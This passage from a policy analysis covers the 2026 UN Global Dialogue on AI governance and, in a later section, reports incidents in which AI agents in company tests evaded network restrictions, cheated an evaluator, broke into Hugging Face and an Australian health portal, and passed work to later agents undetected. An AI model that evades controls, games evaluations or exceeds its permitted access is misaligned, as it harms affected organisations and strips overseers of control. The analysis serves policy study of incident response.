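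Even the technical work of matching the requirements of different AI rules is difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, described trying to do this with an AI model. He said that transparency in an international standard meant that a model should be explainable, whereas under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. The general intention was the same, but the detailed requirements did not match one to one.

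Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, had a better experience. His colleagues were comparing the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code of conduct, with a Southeast Asian framework for advanced models, and found many more similarities than gaps. This may be because general guidance is easier to match than detailed legal duties. If so, governments could agree on common vocabulary fairly soon and still disagree about what a company must prove before releasing a model.

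Rebecca Finlay, the session's other co-chair and head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, came closest to a plan for frontier risk. She wanted the Dialogue to connect the Panel with other safety reports and the network of AI safety institutes, press companies to disclose more, and support third-party verification. She recommended precautionary action, based on independent expert advice, for the most severe risks and for vulnerable groups such as children. Under her proposals, the Dialogue would link institutions that already do the testing, which is more realistic than asking the UN to do it.

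Gill suggested linking regulatory sandboxes in different countries. A sandbox is a controlled setting where companies test an AI application under a regulator's supervision before releasing it generally. Linked sandboxes would let regulators evaluate models together and share evidence. However, his example concerned AI applications in general, and a regulator would still need a frontier developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

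### What governments said about frontier risk

Guterres made the clearest appeal of the two days, putting safety first among four priorities and calling for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. These requests correspond to two of the five functions, agreed limits and joint testing. He has no power to introduce either, and the governments that spoke after him did not discuss his proposals in any detail.

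The Group of 77 and China had other priorities. Gabriela González of Uruguay, who spoke for the group, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". She asked for permanent capacity-building, new voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to implementation, and better coordination within the UN. Her microphone shut off during the fourth point. She did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. She read the Panel's report mainly as confirmation that computing power, data and expertise are too concentrated.

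A smaller group, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia set up, went further on testing. It wanted the Dialogue to promote a framework for cooperation on AI safety. Zambia's ambassador, speaking for the group, asked countries to "share risk assessment tools and safety testing data". This was one of the few specific requests in the governmental statements that would directly help joint testing. The ambassador also defended each country's equal right to develop AI in its own way and objected to unilateral economic measures, which probably refers to sanctions and export controls. Limits on what the group's members may build would be harder to reconcile with these positions than sharing test data would be.

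The United States took part, though it had stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in 2025 and voted against the Panel's members in February. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Baerbock seems to have had Washington in mind when she told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate on AI to look in the UN Charter.

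Tanner and colleagues report that Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official speaking for the EU, asked for independent, credible scientific evidence and warned that countries might compete by lowering their standards. His request supports shared assessment, and his warning is a common argument for agreed limits. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, aligned himself with the EU and added that AI might develop "faster than any of us realize", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

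Tanner and colleagues describe no separate statement by China or Britain. China is associated with both group statements, which show its preferences. State media coverage is weaker evidence of those preferences. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported Guterres's appeals for access and for children's safety, but not his call for baselines for frontier systems.

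Some of the strongest language about control came from countries that build no frontier models. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said AI systems should not be allowed to determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority". He thought voluntary principles were not enough and wanted cross-border cooperation and rules that outsiders can audit. Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, spoke of preventing existential risks, aligning AI with human values and building a strong international legal framework.

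Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, mentioned the possibility of superintelligence and said governments must be ready to adopt binding rules where voluntary ones fall short. His example was military AI, which the Dialogue's mandate excludes. Guterres also went outside the mandate when he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, after acknowledging that the Dialogue was about civilian AI.

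These speeches are some evidence against the idea that a large membership dilutes attention to frontier risk. Eswatini was not at Bletchley, and its prime minister asked for firmer rules than the Bletchley governments had agreed to. But neither Dlamini nor Kavelashvili said which capabilities should trigger limits or which institution should do the auditing, and they could hardly have done so in three or five minutes. Lack of concern was a smaller problem in Geneva than the lack of a proposal that concerned governments could support together.

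### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development and society, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as access.
2. Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
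3. Respect for human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives closer together.

The words "safe", "safety" and "security" do not appear in these four points, although safety was one of the four clusters and most non-governmental groups had ranked it first. The points also do not cover frontier models, thresholds, testing or incidents. The only general reference to risk is the clause about weighing it against opportunities. CADE's account of the whole summary lists similar recurring themes: global divides, capacity, infrastructure, human rights, children and cooperation.

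The Co-Chairs' list covers only points of convergence, so they may have heard a lot about frontier risk and still concluded, correctly, that governments did not agree on it. López told reporters that the summary and the Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings in 2027. A government that wants those to include thresholds can quote the Panel on the dangers, but it cannot quote the Co-Chairs' four points as evidence that other governments want thresholds too.

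Several proposals from the meeting and its aftermath would have served the five functions. The table compares them with the four areas of convergence.

| Function | Proposals in Geneva and afterwards | The four areas of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessment | EU: independent scientific baseline; Finlay: connect the Panel with other safety reports | Knowledge-sharing, as a way to close divides |
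| Agreed limits | Guterres: common baselines for frontier systems; civil society: red lines | None |
| Joint testing | Group of Friends: share test data; Costa Rica: recognise each other's tests | "Interoperable approaches", without reference to tests |
| Incident notification | Costa Rica: compatible incident reports | None |
| Checkable commitments | Eswatini: rules that can be audited; Finlay: third-party verification | None |

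The red lines come from the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote while the summary was still being drafted. They asked the Co-Chairs to name uses of AI that warrant a ban or moratorium, including systems that significantly increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They also wanted governments to converge on incident reporting and asked the Co-Chairs to adopt a precautionary approach as the baseline.

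The coalitions' list also includes mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and manipulative design, and the same document treats intimate deepfakes as safety failures in their own right. That breadth is justified for the people these practices harm now, but it means that even groups that favour strict limits divide their attention between frontier risk and other harms.

The Geneva meeting can also be judged against the framework for testing frontier models that the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed in January. The proposal covered more than one meeting, so the framework did not have to be finished in Geneva. But the four areas of convergence do not mention a testing framework, and work on one would have to start almost from scratch in 2027.

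### Why children made the list

Child protection is the only one of the four areas of convergence that addresses a specific harm. Guterres had laid the groundwork by proposing an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules. If children can access a system, companies should not deploy it without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies should not let their AI generate sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such material. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child with human support.

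The subject had many advocates. Baerbock raised it repeatedly, and UNESCO announced that it was considering a new global instrument to protect young people. Tammsaar, who was also president of the executive board of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said governments could put aside their ideological and political differences on it. Governments can also already see the harm, whereas the evidence for the worst forms of frontier risk still comes from forecasts and laboratory tests.

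The pledge's structure resembles what coordination on frontier risk would need, with a test before release, an independent check and a few things that no system may do. Many of the chatbots that children use run on frontier models, so the testing rule would also cover some of those models, though it would test for harm to children rather than frontier risk. Guterres presented the pledge as a safety measure, but the Co-Chairs placed child protection under human rights. As a result, the word "safety" does not appear in the points of agreement, although the pledge was the meeting's most specific safety proposal.

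### Was the Dialogue meant to do more?

An AFP reporter asked the Co-Chairs whether the meeting would produce anything concrete, such as a joint statement. López pointed to the summary and to a Partnerships Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations present existing projects and look for partners. Tammsaar said that "we can't do everything in 2 days" and that the resolution had set the meeting's length. At the opening he had described the aim as understanding differences better, not eliminating them.

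The mandate supports this defence, since the resolution provides for a summary of each Dialogue and leaves the search for agreed text to the second. That explains why Geneva produced no thresholds, but not why it made so much more progress on capacity-building than on safety. UN agencies used the meeting to launch an improved online directory of AI projects, with a new page on training and fellowships, and reported 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a new capacity-building network, and Guterres said he would soon send the Assembly his recommendations for a global AI fund. Capacity-building already had staff, programmes and the support of a large group of governments before the Dialogue began, while the UN has nothing comparable for testing frontier models or issuing warnings.

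The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! also see capacity as the Dialogue's natural subject. They found no shared understanding on human rights in the published statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay refer to human rights, but the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan do not. Uruguay delivered the Group of 77's statement as well as its own. A bloc of that size can apparently leave out a subject that matters to the country speaking for it, and it could do the same with frontier risk.

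The scholars found little discussion in the statements of a forum that could keep AI development from endangering peace or security. They did find a common interest in having access to the technology and the ability to govern it, which they believe could lead to actual commitments. Their reading fits the summary well, and it suggests that the Dialogue could succeed by its own standards and still do little about frontier risk.

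Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful. The British think tank believes the Dialogue can link existing initiatives and help countries develop shared safety baselines and common evaluation methods. It recommends starting with Costa Rica's plan, and thinks Britain is well placed to rally other medium-sized powers because of its safety research and its contacts with both Washington and Beijing. But it accepts that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. This severely limits what the process can do about frontier risk, because common baselines would then have more support in countries that buy frontier models than in the two that build most of them.

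Chatham House may also overstate what the meeting decided. It says the summit resulted in a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" approach, in which smaller coalitions would work on particular problems. In the official programme, the Dialogue of Dialogues was a 90-minute session near the end for reflecting on the earlier discussions. The fourth area of convergence does favour closer links between existing initiatives, but the Co-Chairs did not assign that work to anyone in the four points.

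Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July were similarly divided. Several were optimistic because the Panel had brought safety and security into a UN debate that might otherwise have stayed focused on capacity-building, and because governments from the global South had a real chance to shape the direction. Others found the discussion abstract and the path forward unclear.

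Baerbock offered a different answer to the complaint that the UN moves too slowly. She told reporters that governments need not wait for all 193 member states to agree, and that progress on climate and human rights had also depended on alliances of willing countries. Her example was India, where, by her account, the AI app Grok quickly lost a feature for undressing women in photographs after the country made clear that it would not accept it. A country with a large market can impose such a limit alone because it can see what the app does. Limiting a model's ability to design a pathogen is harder, because a government may not discover that ability without access to the model and specialists to test it.

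## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who responded

The first Dialogue closed in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Four days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began an attack on Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several cases in which their agents entered other people's computers without permission. In one case, the computers belonged to a foreign government. Incident notification, one of the five functions, is meant for such events, so the summer's events were an early test of the UN track.

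### What the agents did

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page for the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, dates the OpenAI activity to between May and July. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

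The damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruder reached "several credentials" and a limited set of internal data, and that it found no sign of tampering with its public models, Scientific American reports. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

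In the third case, OpenAI's agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Companies and evaluators | Governments and the UN |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breach outside organisations during tests | – |
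| 18 June | OpenAI's agents reach the Medicare portal | – |
| 1–7 July | – | Panel's preliminary report; first Dialogue |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack of unknown origin | – |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents and discloses it | – |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three breaches | – |
| August | OpenAI discovers the Medicare intrusion; METR publishes its investigation (26 August) | – |
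| 8–10 September | OpenAI notifies Australia (10 September) | Dialogue's Co-Chairs publish their summary (8 September) |
| 21 September | – | Panel's brief; Guterres's statement; call by 22 leaders |
| 23 September | Heads of three companies brief the Security Council | Council members state their positions |
| 28–30 September | – | British test results; US trade regulator confirms an investigation |

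The Medicare intrusion happened 18 days before the Dialogue opened. When Costa Rica asked governments there to make their incident reports compatible, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion, and nobody had reported it to the Australian government.

The Hugging Face intrusion came to light quickly because the company detected it in its own systems. According to Booth, Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source four days after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI's monitoring had missed them for much longer. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the first agents passed their work on to two later generations, which operated undetected for weeks.

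An international record of the attack appeared within days, but it was a poor one. The OECD's incident monitor generates entries automatically from news articles, with a warning not to treat them as official views. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), the entry from late July, mentions the FBI's involvement and describes a single autonomous agent. A government that relied on it would have thought one agent was responsible, whereas METR's investigation a month later described hundreds working together. Such a monitor also cannot list an incident before journalists report it, so it did not help Australia.

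### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened. The company took 44 to 74 days to discover what its agents had done, depending on the day in August when it found out, and then another 10 to 40 days to inform the government.

If an international agreement had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard between 9 and 39 days sooner. A health ministry could have used that time to check whether anyone's records were exposed, preserve its logs and close the security gap. But Australia would still have waited at least six weeks, because the company took that long to notice the intrusion. More than half of the delay came from the company's weak monitoring, which a duty to notify would not fix unless it also required companies to monitor for intrusions.

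Such a duty to search might have made the larger difference. On 21 July OpenAI knew that its agents had left a test and attacked a third party. A rule could have required it then to search the records of similar runs and tell every affected country what it found. OpenAI may have made its August discovery through such a search, since it came so soon after the Hugging Face affair, but without a rule a company can choose whether to search, how thoroughly and how fast.

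An agreement between governments would also have needed a way to get information from OpenAI, a private firm, because the United States can only pass on what it knows. If American law did not require OpenAI to inform the US government, the United States could have met a duty to inform Australia without anyone in Australia learning anything. OpenAI told Australia directly, which was probably faster than going through two governments. It is less clear that a company would do the same for a country where it has few customers and no contacts in the ministry.

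The rule would also have to define which incidents count. If it covered only events with deaths or heavy financial losses, neither the Hugging Face incident nor, as far as is known, the Medicare one would have qualified. These cases deserved attention more for how the agents behaved than for the harm they caused. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes a scale better suited to such cases. It runs from normal operation at level 0 to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms at level 5. A threshold on this scale would have covered an intrusion that did no lasting damage. Governments would still have to agree on the level of each case, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a lower one.

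### Companies, evaluators and national authorities

Only the companies could stop the agents. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and devoted more computing power to monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also warned that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies chose these measures themselves, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

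METR supplied most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour. It concluded that their actions seemed directed mainly at working out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers. That finding matters for policy because it means a large attack can grow out of a trivial aim. But METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it can carry out another such investigation only if a developer gives it access.

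People in the field had reason to expect the lag in detection. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to respond under time pressure to a loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Monitoring and response fell well behind what current and near-future models could do.

Among national bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, came closest to testing whether such incidents could happen again. On 28 September it reported on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had examined before release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in a full simulation, Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6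 Sol. A rate measured with safeguards off does not predict how often the public version would misbehave, but the comparison supports the Panel's argument that greater competence can make misalignment worse. The institute also had a kind of access to an American model that no UN body has.

The American response took longer to develop. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures from two other developers and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, was not a neutral observer, having treated loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios's *FTC probes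 OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it should not be counted as a response to the summer's events.

Australia's parliament has taken up the Medicare case. It can publicly question OpenAI about the 84 days, but the company's records and most of its staff are in another jurisdiction.

### What came from the UN track

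The Panel's brief of 21 September was the UN track's main response. It explained why the agents misbehaved. It also said that AI failures can pass from one company or country to another, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern, which is directly relevant to notification. The summer's incidents support this, since Hugging Face knew about one intrusion, Anthropic about three others and, from August, OpenAI about a fifth. Anyone judging how common such behaviour was would have needed to know about all five intrusions.

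The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". This definition is useful to governments because it depends on whether control is reliable and does not require a catastrophe. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release that accompanied the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

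The brief's first explanation is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. Common Dreams quotes it as finding failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". People who think the incident was mainly a badly secured test can therefore cite the Panel too. But the Panel argues that better security addresses the environment without changing the agents' goals, and that agents that understand their safeguards may plan around them.

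Since the Panel may not make recommendations, the brief reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems and presents their approaches as options. Qinghua Lu, one of the few safety specialists on the Panel, named incident reporting first among the practices other industries had learned. This is about as close as the Panel can come to asking for an international reporting system.

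In his statement supporting the brief, Guterres also welcomed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration that Finland and Norway organised outside the UN track, on the margins of the General Assembly. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment, governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed it eleven days after his government learned about the Medicare incident. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore also signed, so concern about frontier models extended beyond rich Western states.

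The list does not include the United States, China, Britain, France or India. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would personally prefer a new body inside the UN system, according to *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* by the Korean broadcaster SBS. He added that the choice should stay open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it came from the UN.

The Dialogue produced less. The Co-Chairs' summary came out almost two months after the attack on Hugging Face but only recorded what people had said in Geneva. The next session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the attack.

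### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The speakers represented both the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the company they had attacked. Bengio, who had addressed the Council a year earlier, spoke again, this time as Co-Chair of the Panel. He called the dangers "real and imminent", according to the Reuters report in Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

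Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. These cover four of the five functions. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every member state could support. His company would have to follow such rules, which makes his requests more credible, but large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, which makes them less so.

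Delangue also wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he considered the biggest risk to be the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and the rest. He said Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself against the attack, and that open-source models were important for that reason. His business depends on open models, but it was also the victim of the attack, and a government sceptical of frontier risk could fairly quote his warning to the Council against "fear-based narratives".

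Altman spoke more generally. He told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that international cooperation was necessary. His company had notified Australia 13 days earlier.

The governments disagreed on how to respond. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. France called for an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. But the United States did not oppose every exchange of warnings, since it was already discussing a separate notification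 system with China.

### Why the Council is a different kind of forum

The Security Council has 15 members, five permanent and ten serving two-year terms. It can meet within hours when a threat to peace seems to require it, while the Dialogue meets once a year. The military exclusion in Resolution 79/325 does not apply to the Council, so it could discuss an army's use of a frontier model as well as a criminal's. In 2004 it used its binding powers to require all states to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Amodei's ban on AI-made biological weapons would fit that precedent well.

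Such a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it, including the United States and China, which both have companies it might restrict. The Council would therefore be close to useless for this purpose unless the two already agree. The veto does not prevent discussion, however, so the Council could still give a serious incident more political weight than the Dialogue can.

The Council's membership is the other difficulty. Australia has no seat in 2026. The Council may invite Australia to speak about a matter that affects it, but Australia would have no vote. In the Dialogue, it would take part on the same terms as the United States. In a comment on the Council's 2025 AI debate, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and that the technology moves faster than diplomatic consensus. The complaint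 about speed also applies to the UN track.

Bengio's appearance shows one way the Panel and the Security Council can work together. The Panel's work informs the Dialogue under the resolution, but its findings also reached the Council within two days of publication. The Panel can tell Council members what happened without first persuading 193 governments, though any permanent member can veto a resolution responding to its findings.

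### Was the UN absent or never invited?

The summer can be read as a failure for the UN. Agents entered systems at several organisations and at a foreign government's health scheme. The UN is the one organisation to which nearly every affected country belongs, but it had nobody to receive a report or pass one on. Its website had called the Panel an "early-warning system", yet the UN learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the companies, as everyone else did. On this reading, the UN was absent the first time its AI efforts would have been useful, and a non-profit, a British institute and the police responded instead.

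The defence of both bodies is that nobody had given them the job of responding to incidents. At the Panel's first meeting, Guterres described its task as bringing "independent, credible science into the global conversation" and contrasted this with the earlier advisory body's policy work (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Similarly, the IPCC's critics do not blame it for not fighting forest fires.

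The defence is right about the two bodies. The Panel did what its mandate allows and could hardly have acted much sooner, because the most informative evidence appeared only on 26 August. A brief in early August would have had to rely on the two companies' own accounts.

But this defence does not excuse the governments, which left out the advisory body's idea of voluntary incident sharing when they wrote the mandate. It is harder to say whether that omission did any harm in 2026. OpenAI did not need the UN's help to contact the Australian government, and a UN desk would not have helped it discover the intrusion any earlier. The omission probably mattered more for countries that OpenAI and Anthropic had no reason to contact. A health ministry with no AI specialists could have learned from a UN bulletin in July that agents were leaving their tests and that it should check its own logs, but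 it had to learn this from the news instead.

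## Smaller groups of states working on AI

Two days after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in Washington, without the UN, that their countries would warn each other about serious AI incidents. Other groups of states also work on parts of frontier risk, including a network of government testing institutes, the G7, the G20 and a new organisation in Shanghai. Some of them could take on functions that the UN track lacks, but they could also lose staff, money and attention to it.

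### The network of testing institutes

The network of AI safety institutes that leaders planned at Seoul began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China and India are not members.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first joint test that autumn. According to a report by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual general knowledge, none of which is a dangerous skill. They wanted to see how much results depend on who runs the test, so they recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of answers, and used two different software platforms. If only one institute cuts off long answers, the same model can pass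 at one and fail at another. In a test of hacking skills, such a difference could determine whether a government considers a model safe.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next two exercises. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, a weakness that the UN Panel later highlighted. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The other exercise, described in the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Both exercises aimed to improve the shared method that joint testing needs, which is different from judging a new model before its release.

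At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's press release on the change, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and never uses "risk". It presents public trust as a condition for adopting AI, and adoption as a source of jobs and growth. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

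The language changed more than the membership or the technical work. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists all ten, including the United States. They also completed their first joint guidance, written for third-party evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, set them up so that results are comparable, keep records, and bring out a model's full ability. The last of these matters for frontier risk because poor testing can make a dangerous model look harmless.

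The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, presents this work as a service to businesses and governments deciding how to adopt AI. The same methods can help a bank choose a chatbot or an institute test whether a model can design a pathogen. This neutral purpose may have made it easier for Washington to stay in the network, though neither government has said so. But it also means a member can now contribute fully without testing for dangerous capabilities.

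Even close partners cannot share everything. In a paper that UK AISI describes, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as test data on cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. This makes the results that matter most for frontier risk among the hardest to share.

Testing unreleased models also depends on agreements between developers and individual governments. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, President Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to models before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead it, part of the process is classified, and its connection to the institute's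 tests is unclear. If the most important information about new models goes through this scheme, the American institute will have less to share with its nine partners, which would harm joint testing more than the new name.

The network has made more progress on joint testing than any other intergovernmental group, and its guidance could help outsiders check a company's claims. But it does not set limits on models or provide a system for warning governments about incidents.

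### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume an official dialogue on AI. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at such a dialogue "shambolic" because the two sides had not prepared for it and arrived with different expectations of the agenda. David Edelman, who takes part in unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, says such exchanges rest on mutual interest, not trust. Both governments worry that criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

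The two countries prepared better this time. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and said both sides would use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

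China's version is similar but not identical. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compares the two governments' statements. The table also draws on a 10 November speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
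|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Shared risks, and misunderstandings between the two systems | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incidents | Direct channel for alerts about serious incidents | Channel for communication about AI incidents |
| Testing before release | Exchange of best practices | Not in the public summary |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |

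The two sides agree on the incident channel, which matters most for frontier risk. Only the American side mentions testing, so the talks could again suffer from the mismatch Hass described.

If an American company's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers in Wuhan, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might take it for a US government operation. A call from Washington within hours could prevent a dangerous mistake. According to EconoTimes, the political scientist Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warning that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

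As the Medicare case showed, such a channel works only if companies notice and report incidents. It also connects only two countries, so it would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). States could not have discussed this in the UN track, because its mandate excludes military AI. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military agreement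 does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, neither side can easily hold the other to it, and checking compliance would be harder still.

There is no confirmation that the separate exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as planned for that month, so the presidents' meeting apparently did not replace it.

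UDN also reports that Bessent and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the September talks, and that officials were preparing the next round within the two countries' trade consultations. This means senior officials who meet often discuss AI, but it also exposes the talks to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders still met, but an emergency warning system has to keep working during worse disputes.

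### The World AI Cooperation Organization

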